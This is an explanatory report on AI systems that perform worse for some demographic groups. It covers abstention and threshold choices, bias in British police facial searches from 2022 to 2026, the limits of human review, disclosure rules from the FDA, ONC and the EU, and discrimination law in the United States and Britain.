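| Right overall, if the doctor gets 60% of them right | 900 | 630 |

Abstention works for group A because the system gives low confidence scores to most of its mistakes there, whereas it gives high scores to most of its mistakes in group B. The model that associated a collapsed lung with a drain could behave this way. It may classify patients without a drain as healthy with high confidence, and give a low score only when it detects some sign of disease. Abstention would then remove the low-confidence cases and keep the patients whose collapsed lung the model missed with high confidence.

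Whether patients gain depends on how the doctor compares with the model on the cases the system passes on. In group B, the model would have been right about 310 of those 400 cases, or 77.5%. A doctor who gets 80% right would give the group 10 more correct answers than the model, while one who gets 60% right would give it 70 fewer. A hospital should measure doctors' accuracy on such cases before it turns abstention on, since their average accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how they do on hard ones.

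*Unequal Uncertainty* favors what it calls selective friction, in which the system shows its uncertain answer with a warning. In group B this would keep the 310 correct answers that abstention discards. But the doctor still has to work out which flagged answers to reject, and neither method catches high-confidence mistakes. To catch those, the hospital needs a rule that does not use the model's confidence, such as sending everyone in group B to a doctor.

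Abstention can also be a way to refuse people service without saying so. A lender could set its system to be "unsure" about applicants from certain districts and send them to a manual review that takes three weeks. If it diverts 200 applicants and 30% of them give up, it has avoided 60 unwanted customers without formally rejecting any. An auditor can look for this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If its confidence for a district is 60% but it is right 92% of the time there, the confidence is too low, whether by design or by accident. The auditor should also check how many of the diverted applicants eventually got a loan, and how long they waited.

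### Why one threshold gives different false positive rates

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people, taken when police detained them. An officer who has a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, can search the database for similar faces. The software scores how closely each face matches the suspect's and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that police ran about 25,000 of these searches a month in 2025.

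For such a search, the false positive rate is how often it returns somebody when the person in the picture is not in the database. This rate can differ greatly between groups that share a threshold. In an invented example, the highest score for a wrong person averages 0.50 when the person in the picture is from group A and 0.60 when they are from group B. The right person, if present in the database, scores 0.85 on average in both groups. All the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06.

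| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Right person found, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.04% | 4.8% | 99% |
| 0.80 | almost 0% | 0.04% | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.70, a modest difference in average scores becomes a hundredfold difference in false positives, because the threshold is much farther out in the tail of group A's curve than of group B's. Software can score strangers from one group as more alike if its training data included too few faces from that group for it to learn the features that tell them apart. Members of a group are also more likely to be falsely matched if police have detained many people from that group, because the database then contains more lookalikes.

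Raising the threshold to 0.80 nearly eliminates the false positives, but the software then misses a fifth of the people it should find. British police faced a similar choice in 2024.

### The Police National Database, 2022 to 2026

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found that an updated version of the software returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but had more false positives for women than for men. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal police documents, report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned fuller tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute.

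The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) quotes the laboratory's results at one of the lower thresholds.

| Person in the picture | False positive rate | False alerts per 1,000 searches with no true match |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

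Almost all false alerts for Black people were for Black women, whose false alert rate was about 25 times that of Black men. Results broken down only by ethnicity would not have shown this. These rates are for that lower setting, and Wilding and Boffey say the Home Office and the police refused to disclose which setting was in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, and was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

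The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned in September that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents, this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of limited use, and the council reversed the change the following month.

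Ministers first heard of the bias that same month, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. The Home Office had the final report in April 2025 and published it that December. At 25,000 searches a month, police ran roughly 350,000 searches between the reversal and publication.

The forces' objection is worth testing carefully, because a lost lead can mean that a violent offender goes free. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost leads were any good. The example that follows applies two sets of invented assumptions to 1,000 searches.

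| | Mostly good leads | Mostly false leads |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the database | 500 | 100 |
| Searches that return the right person (99% of those) | 495 | 99 |
| False positive rate for everyone else | 5% | 50% |
| Searches that return only wrong people | 25 | 450 |
| Searches with a possible match | 520 | 549 |

Both totals are close to the 560 that police saw. In the first case, cutting the number to 140 would lose at least 355 good leads and avoid at most 25 false ones, so the forces would have been right to complain. In the second, at least 310 of the lost leads would be false, so the forces would have been complaining mainly about losing wrong suspects. The laboratory's figures favour the first case, but a rate of 50% is conceivable if pictures from real cases are blurry enough.

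The police could have tested the effect of the higher threshold by taking a few hundred searches from before the change, counting the candidates that investigators later confirmed, and checking how many of these would have passed it. The results for each group would have shown who bore the harm of getting the extra leads. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* comes closer to providing the missing evidence. It reports that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead. Those searches may differ too much from the English ones to compare, but a count of useful leads is the right measure.

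The police forces could also have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed the lower one, with a second reviewer, for the most serious crimes. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". That is fair if the forces had lost only convenience, but if they had also lost hundreds of good leads, the interests of the victims of those crimes should count too.

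At the time, few people outside the police and the ministry could argue either side. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been in regular contact with both but learned of the bias only shortly before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the ICO was still discussing the problem with the Home Office the following spring. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on a watchlist.

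When it published the report, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", and would test it in early 2026. That claim is limited to particular settings, so a force that later lowers the threshold to get more leads could bring the variation back. The Home Office should therefore publish the new threshold and say who may change it.

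The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary from a company that sells face-matching software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That rate is hard to reconcile with the 14% produced under the higher threshold of 2024, unless the inspectors counted matches differently.

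Earlier the same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced that the government intends to pass a law on police use of facial recognition and create an independent body to enforce standards. That body could require police to record and justify any change of threshold.

### Does human review catch the errors?

The Home Office's main reply to its critics is that people, rather than the software, make every decision. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks the match again and must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place long before the tests, and that police have since reissued the training. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

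Human review reduces the number of false matches, but if reviewers are equally good with every group, the ratio between groups stays the same. Suppose they reject 90% of false matches. False matches per 1,000 searches with no true match then fall from 0.4 to 0.04 for white people and from 55 to 5.5 for Black people. If reviewers reject only 80% of the false matches for Black people, 11 remain. Such a gap is plausible because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of an ethnicity they see less often.

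The reviewer's task is also harder than it sounds, because the software has searched millions of photographs for the faces most like the suspect's, and a wrong candidate is usually a good lookalike. An operator who compares the same two pictures has no new information to correct the software with. The most valuable part of the review is the last step, in which an officer checks where the person was that evening, because it adds information that the pictures don't contain.

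The inspectors found problems with human review. CaraComp reports that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Without records, nobody can reliably count the people whom officers questioned because of a false match, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that review works. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

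Research on other kinds of decision suggests that the police are not unusual. *Unequal Uncertainty* reviews studies in which people often accepted a model's wrong recommendations. In these studies, explaining a recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. The paper also cites Angelova and colleagues, who found that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already better off. A few reviewers outperformed the model, but nobody has a good way to identify them in advance.

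Warnings may not help much either. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to see a computer's prediction of whether an offender would commit another crime, if it came with five written warnings. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that these warnings probably don't make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on its score. Reissuing guidance to police operators has the same weakness.

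An organisation that relies on reviewers can test them. A police force could mix lookalikes it knows are false matches into the operators' ordinary work and record how many they accept. With 200 tests per group, an acceptance rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the software's score, which makes them less likely to anchor on it.

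Human review is more promising when the reviewer has information the system lacks and time to use it. A dermatologist who checks an AI system's answer can examine the lesion in person, feel it and order a biopsy. A safety driver in a robotaxi has little information that the car lacks and little time to act on it.

### Separate thresholds for each group, and when each restriction suits

In the invented face-matching example, the police could use a threshold of 0.70 for group A and 0.80 for group B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 0.04%. But the police would find 99% of the suspects from group A who are in the database and only 80% of those from group B, so more crimes by members of group B would go unsolved. The victims of those crimes may often belong to group B too.

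Separate thresholds do much less harm when all of a group's scores are shifted in the same direction. If the right person also scored 0.10 higher in group B, a threshold of 0.80 would find 99% there as well, and nobody would lose anything. Something similar may be true of the chest X-ray model that missed more disease in young adults but also gave them fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their disease, but would also bring their false alarm rate closer to everyone else's. Before setting one, a hospital should plot the scores of ill and healthy patients in each group and check whether both curves have shifted.

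The hospital also has to know each patient's group, which is easy when groups are defined by age. For a face search, an officer would have to judge the ethnicity of a stranger in a blurry picture, and if the officer got it wrong, the search would use the wrong threshold. Rare errors are also hard to measure. At a false positive rate of 0.04%, a laboratory needs about 25,000 searches per group to see ten false positives. *Unequal Uncertainty* lists separate thresholds among the alternatives an organisation should consider before it resorts to abstention, though explicit rules for different groups may be unlawful discrimination in Britain.

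A higher threshold for everyone avoids the need to sort people, and suits cases in which a false positive does serious harm and the lost matches are mostly worthless. The police never established that the matches they would lose were mostly worthless. If those matches are valuable, the only real solution is a better algorithm, and its developer should have to show results at the threshold that police will use. Even good algorithms can have very different error rates for different groups. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system of March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, which might be acceptable, but a men's rate of 0.04% would put the women's at 14%.

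Excluding a group works best when the software can identify its members from a reliable record and they can get decent care without the tool, as with small children who need an X-ray. It is a poor fit for teenagers online, because the company has to guess which users are teenagers. Abstention, where the model leaves uncertain cases to a person, is useful when the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes in every group and the person does better on those cases than the model would. If a model makes mistakes with high confidence for one group and the hospital can't tell who belongs to it, changing the threshold probably won't fix the problem either. The hospital then needs to give everyone a second test or wait for a better model.

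## Disclosing a known failure

A hospital can't arrange second readings for the patients an AI system fails, and a city can't ask robotaxis to stay away from schools, until someone tells them about the failure. The developer usually knows first and decides whom to tell. Cruise announced cuts to its daytime robotaxi service without mentioning children, and Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face searches only shortly before the public did.

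### Who can act on the information

| Audience | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Refuse approval, restrict the system, order a recall | Full test results, including how few people the developer tested in some groups |
| Purchaser, such as a hospital | Buy something else, set conditions in the contract, test locally | Results for each group, in conditions like its own |
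| Professional user, such as a doctor | Check or ignore a particular result | Whether this patient is in the group, and what to do |
| Affected person | Refuse, or ask for a human decision | Their own risk with and without the system |
| Public | Press for change, check the company's claims | Data that outsiders can examine |

A 200-page test report suits a regulator, but a doctor on a night shift needs one line about the patient in the next bed.

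Pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the road with robotaxis, so disclosure of a failure protects them only if it reaches someone with power over the cars, usually a regulator. Publishing the failure figures still helps, because other people can then see whether the regulator acted.

The public sometimes has to go to court for such figures. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is testing AI that reviews requests for treatment in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the test through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The records also show that Medicare's administrators had sent compliance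 demands to four of the six companies involved without saying so publicly.

### What the FDA recommends

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published two relevant drafts in January 2025. As of early December 2026, neither appears to be final, and final versions would still contain recommendations, not requirements.

The first draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers of AI devices analyse their results by patient group. It includes a sample model card, which is a short standard summary of a model's purpose, development and performance. It also shows how a maker could include such a card in the summary that the FDA publishes for each device it clears.

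The second, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), covers the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Oximeters need not contain AI, but they raise the same question about disclosure because skin pigment can affect their accuracy. An oximeter that reads too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The draft recommends testing across the range of skin tones. According to Healthcare Dive, it also recommends a prominent statement on any device that performs comparably across them. The FDA proposes to list online the devices that pass its review, and intends to review data on existing devices within 30 days, as Undark (2025) reported. In June 2026 the FDA still described the document as a draft.

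Makers are easier to persuade to accept a label on good devices than a warning on bad ones, but a missing label is ambiguous. Suppose 100 models are on sale, of which 30 carry the label, 20 failed the test and 50 were never tested. A nurse holding one of the 70 unlabeled models can't tell whether it failed or was never tested, and may not know that there is a label to look for.

Voluntary guidance has a poor record on disclosure. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing oximeters on people with varied skin tones. Sleep Review describes a study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, who searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some makers may have run tests that their summaries don't mention, and a summary that mentions skin colour may describe a very small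 test. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and other researchers welcomed the FDA's new draft guidance but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. They also noted that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago.

### The American model card rule ends in December

Electronic health record software often includes tools that predict which patients will develop sepsis or return to hospital after discharge. The FDA does not review many of these tools. Since January 2025, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required federally certified software to come with a description of each predictive tool its developer supplies, covering 31 items. ONC has now repealed this requirement, effective December 28, 2026. The GAO's *Department of Health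 and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives that date for most of the new rule containing the repeal.

The rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires developers to describe a tool's known risks and limitations, including any populations for which they caution users against applying it. They must also describe how well the training data represent different groups and report the tool's "fairness" in test data, but the rule doesn't define fairness or list the groups to compare. Developers may mark some items as unavailable, including fairness in data from a different source than the training data. A card could therefore comply with the rule but omit the most useful figure, since a gap that is small at the original hospital can be much larger at another, as the chest X-ray models showed.

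According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the repeal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects the whole package, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, to save $1.55 billion, so the saving from the model cards alone must be smaller. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers also no longer have a duty to manage their tools' risks and keep the information current.

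Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some said the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. The legal text supports them, since it requires access for "a limited set of identified users", not for every bedside clinician. How often doctors open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value. ONC's argument would have been stronger if it had shown that purchasing teams also ignored the cards.

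After December 28, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the purchase contract, and again at each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the seller's standard terms. Small rural hospitals are also the least able to run their own tests.

### The EU's duty and its new dates

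The EU's AI Act goes further than the American drafts by creating a legal duty. Under Article 13, the maker of a high-risk system must give instructions to the organisations that use it. These must cover, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

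None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU published a regulation amending the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the regulation in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those police use to identify faces, as December 2, 2027. For AI embedded in products, which includes many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where other law already contains similar ones. Medical devices are among the areas the Commission could choose, so the duties for a skin-cancer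 tool may change before they start.

The duty also has limits. The instructions go to the hospital, and nothing in Article 13 obliges the hospital to pass the error rates on to patients. A maker that says its tool is only for adults need not report results for children as an intended group, although running every X-ray through the tool, including children's, is surely foreseeable misuse. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so this article won't require a robotaxi company to state its miss rate for children.

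### How much developers publish

The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 331 of them that year, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Few of their public summaries show how well the device works for different people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that only 60 summaries (8.7%) reported a bias assessment. Of these, 49 covered sex and 37 covered age.

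Newer summaries more often report the race or ethnicity of test participants. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries did so for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. An earlier study of devices up to 2023, cited in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, had found 3.6%. But reporting who took part doesn't show how well the device worked for each group. Among the older devices that reported a sample size, the median was 300. If 10% of those 300 participants were Black and a fifth of the Black participants had the disease, the miss rate for Black patients would be based on six people.

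*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined in Japan gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner brand. One of these found 65% of lung nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, a difference a hospital can use when choosing software for its scanners.

A regulator may know more about a product than the public record shows. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) points out that makers submit more to the FDA than the FDA publishes, partly because some of it is confidential. That is some comfort to patients, but a hospital can't compare two products using results that the FDA hasn't published.

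Journal articles don't fill the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Most studies gave some breakdown of their patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14%) reported both the number of patients in each group and the results for each. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report both than older ones. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference either, so a wish to hide bad results is not an obvious explanation. Researchers may not have thought to look, or may have had too few patients to make it worthwhile.

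An overall figure can conceal a great deal. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients tested. Out of 100 people with the disease, it would miss 16. In the worst case for women, all 16 would be among the 47 women:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share = 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 66%

For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the typical share of Asian patients in these datasets, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero, because there are more misses than people in the group. These figures are limits rather than estimates, since sensitivity for women would be 66% only if the product found every case in men. The formula should also use the group's share of ill patients rather than all patients, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. If women were only 30% of ill patients, their limit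 would fall to 47%.

Many existing studies are too small to produce precise subgroup results. Walston and colleagues estimate that a typical tuberculosis study needs at least 139 patients of each sex with the disease, and that 14 of 21 datasets may be too small. A law that required subgroup results would therefore oblige companies to recruit more patients or publish wide intervals. Wide intervals are still worth publishing because they show buyers how uncertain the results are.

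Chatbot companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave results on a multiple-choice exam in several languages. The model scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Few people who type in Yoruba will read a system card, but if the app showed them the gap, those who also speak English could switch to it for important questions. An exam score also doesn't measure how often the model gives dangerous medical advice in their language.

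### Whether people act on a warning

Very little research directly tests whether clinicians rely less on a system after being told that it errs more often for patients like the one they are treating, though two experiments come close.

In a 2023 study by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon, 225 people used an AI to help them spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. Some also received short descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI handled well or badly. These descriptions could make people more accurate, partly by helping them notice the AI's failures and partly by making them rely on it more where it did well. This is encouraging for notices that describe specific failures, but misidentifying a bird has no consequences, and the participants were not busy clinicians.

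In the other, less encouraging experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the AI had supposedly relied on, which could have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The improvement of about 2 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

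Those clinicians had to discover the bias for themselves. A notice that states it plainly might work better, but that needs testing. A hospital could plant wrong AI results among old cases and show the notice to a random half of its doctors. If doctors accepted 40% of the wrong results without the notice and 30% with it, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 7 points with 400 wrong results in each group, or somewhat more because each doctor reads many cases. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct results, since the notice could make them distrust the AI altogether.

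### A specimen notice

Imagine software called Rayline that reads chest X-rays in emergency departments. If it flags pneumonia, a doctor follows up the same day. If it doesn't, the X-ray waits until the next day for a radiologist. Its maker finds that it misses too many cases in young women and could issue this warning:

> Performance may vary between patient populations. Users should exercise clinical judgement.

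That is true of every medical device, and it gives a doctor no reason to do anything differently for any particular patient. A useful notice would look more like the following example, in which all the figures are invented.

| Rayline 3.2 | Notice of December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Group | Women aged 18 to 40 |
| Failure | The software misses 22 in 100 cases of pneumonia (95% interval 17 to 28), against 8 in 100 for other adults (7 to 9) |
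| Number tested | 200 women in this group and 1,500 other adults, all with confirmed pneumonia |
| Baseline | Radiologists working alone missed 15 in 100 on the same 200 women's X-rays (11 to 21) |
| Action | A radiologist reads these X-rays the same day, before seeing the software's result. Follow up if either finds pneumonia |
| Expected effect | Misses fall to about 9 in 100, with more false alarms |
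| Not known | The miss rate in pregnant women, as the test included only six |
| Next review | June 1, 2027, or the next software update if that is sooner |

The 9 in 100 is the share of cases that both the software and the radiologists missed. The software missed 44 of the 200 cases, and radiologists found 26 of those, which leaves 18 that neither found. A maker can calculate this figure only if it has the radiologists and the software read the same X-rays. The figure also assumes that the radiologist reads each X-ray before seeing the software's result.

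This notice is probably most useful to whoever configures the hospital's software, because they can use the patient's recorded age and sex to send these X-rays to the same-day queue automatically, so no doctor has to remember to do it. If the emergency department X-rays 600 women in this age group a year, a radiologist has fewer than two extra X-rays to read each day.

The patient needs a much shorter version: "Our software misses more pneumonia in women your age, so a doctor will also read your X-ray today. Come back if your breathing gets worse." The maker should test that wording on patients, as it would any other instruction.

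Lui and Wang propose something similar for the FDA's public summaries. Makers would publish error rates for each group, with uncertainty intervals and clinical implications, and name the populations that nobody has assessed. Lui and Wang present this as a starting point for research, and no one has yet shown that it would help hospitals make better choices.

### Objections to disclosure

Critics worry that a warning shifts work from the system's developer to its users. Lui and Wang hypothesize that public summaries may leave hospitals and clinicians to manage uncertainty that nobody resolved before approval. The work clearly shifts in the Rayline example, because the developer built the flawed software and the hospital supplies the extra radiologist. If each extra reading costs $20, the hospital pays $12,000 a year. A contract can make the developer pay that until it repairs the software,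 which also gives it a reason to do so quickly. Without such a term, and leaving aside any liability for failure to warn, a warning can be the cheapest option for a developer that doesn't plan to fix the flaw.

Naming a group can also stigmatise it. Readers may conclude that young women are difficult patients, or that dark skin is a defect, when the fault is in the software. It helps to write "the software misses more cases in this group" rather than "this group is hard to diagnose". Privacy is a harder problem. If a tool does worse on people with HIV, an on-screen warning that appears only for them reveals their diagnosis to anyone who can see the screen. The hospital could instead send their X-rays to a second reader without displaying a reason.

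A warning may deter people who would still benefit. In the specimen case, a cautious hospital that reads only the line about 22 misses in 100 might switch Rayline off for young women and go back to radiologists alone. Radiologists alone miss 15 in 100, while the radiologist and the software together miss 9, so the hospital would miss six more diagnoses in every 100 cases. The notice therefore has to include the baseline and the recommended action as well as the error rate. *One Size Fits None* (2025) likewise argues that people can go on using a model once they know where it performs worse, especially since equal performance for every group may not be achievable. It adds that a known gap should prompt work to improve results for that group.

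Disclosure can also put the companies that test most carefully at a disadvantage. Rayline's maker tested 200 young women and has to publish a miss rate of 22%. Suppose a rival tested ten, missed one and advertises 10%. With so few tested, the rival's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Its product could be much worse than Rayline, but a buyer who compares only the published rates will choose it. A regulator can correct this by requiring every maker to publish the number tested in each group next to the error rate, including groups where that number is zero.

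## What the law forbids and who is liable

No general law in the United States, Britain or the EU forbids selling or using an AI system just because it works worse for some people. The maker of Rayline, the invented X-ray software, may keep selling it unless a more specific law forbids it. Apart from road permits, vehicle recalls and disclosure rules, the laws most likely to apply concern discrimination, defective products and consumer protection. Under some of these laws, a company is liable only if it meant to treat people differently, while under others it is liable even if it didn't know about the failure.

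### Intent and effect in American law

A hospital that refuses to X-ray Black patients is discriminating intentionally. If a hospital instead runs the same model on everyone and the model misses more disease in Black patients, lawyers call the result disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice has unequal effects. Most subgroup failures are cases of disparate impact.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most American hospitals. The Supreme Court reads it as covering only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal agencies' regulations also prohibited disparate impact, but after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only the agencies could enforce that prohibition.

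In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to drop disparate-impact liability. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December, and the Department of Transportation has since made the same change. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on July 23, 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI", though some other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise such claims.

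A decision-maker can know that a policy will disadvantage a group without legally intending that result. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave veterans priority for government jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that legislators, who knew the law would disadvantage women, had acted in spite of that effect, not because of it. A hospital could make the same defence if it kept a model because it helps most patients, knowing that it does worse for Black patients.

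The hospital's records could still count against it, because HHS will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. If managers had rejected a free repair after learning that only Black patients would benefit, an investigator would have a much stronger case.

The Department of Justice argues that disparate-impact liability makes organisations pay to look for disparities they may not know about, then pushes them to use race to even out the results. But a developer can often repair software without treating anyone differently by race. For instance, if a model was trained on a biased label, retraining it on a better one changes the model for every patient.

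### The health-care rule on decision tools

A separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to the tools that federally funded health-care providers use to support clinical decisions. It comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which also covers sex, age and disability. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* notes that the rule's definition includes these tools whether or not they are automated.

The regulation, as published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, forbids providers to discriminate through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. A hospital that responded to Rayline's notice by sending young women's X-rays to a radiologist would be in a much better position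 under this rule than one that did nothing in response.

The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, not its errors. A sepsis score that uses a patient's age is clearly covered, but a model that receives only the pixels of an X-ray may not be, even if it misses more disease in women. The cost-based risk score that understated Black patients' illness did not use race as an input, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would still have had to identify it. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are.

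The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions to the extent that they covered gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) lists those provisions, and 92.210 is not among them. HHS says it will keep enforcing the rest, and it can ultimately cut off a provider's federal funding. It is doubtful that HHS would act against an unintended racial gap after its change to Title VI, although that change did not amend this rule. HHS does not appear to have published a decision against a hospital over a biased AI tool.

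### Britain's duty to investigate

British public bodies must consider discrimination before it happens. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality.

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition at public events, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the trial. A lower court found no breach of the equality duty because nobody had suggested at the start that the software might be biased. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) because the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was, though the judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. A public body can therefore breach this duty by failing to check for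 bias, even if its system works equally well for everyone.

The police pointed out that two people, including at least one officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal replied that the duty concerns how a body reaches its decision, and that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The software's manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias. Public Law Project's *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision making* concludes from the case that public bodies can't avoid the duty by choosing not to gather evidence or by relying on a manufacturer's broad assurances.

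A police force that tests its software, finds a gap between groups, considers it seriously and carries on may still comply with the public sector equality duty. On this point Bridges won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, reports the court's view that a duty about process matters because good processes tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies accountable. The police chiefs who reversed the higher face-matching threshold in 2024 already had test results. A court would ask whether they had weighed the effect on women and Black people as well as the investigative leads lost at the higher threshold.

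Someone who is worse off because of a biased system can also claim indirect discrimination, and in Britain the law covers private services too. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Under that test, the police might have to explain why they could not have used the lower threshold only for serious crimes.

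### Excluding a group for its own protection

Selective deployment can carry more legal risk than releasing a tool that fails some patients, because it treats people differently on purpose. A kind motive is not a general defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council had tried to help pensioners by letting people swim free from state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was unlawful sex discrimination against a 61-year-old man, despite the council's motive.

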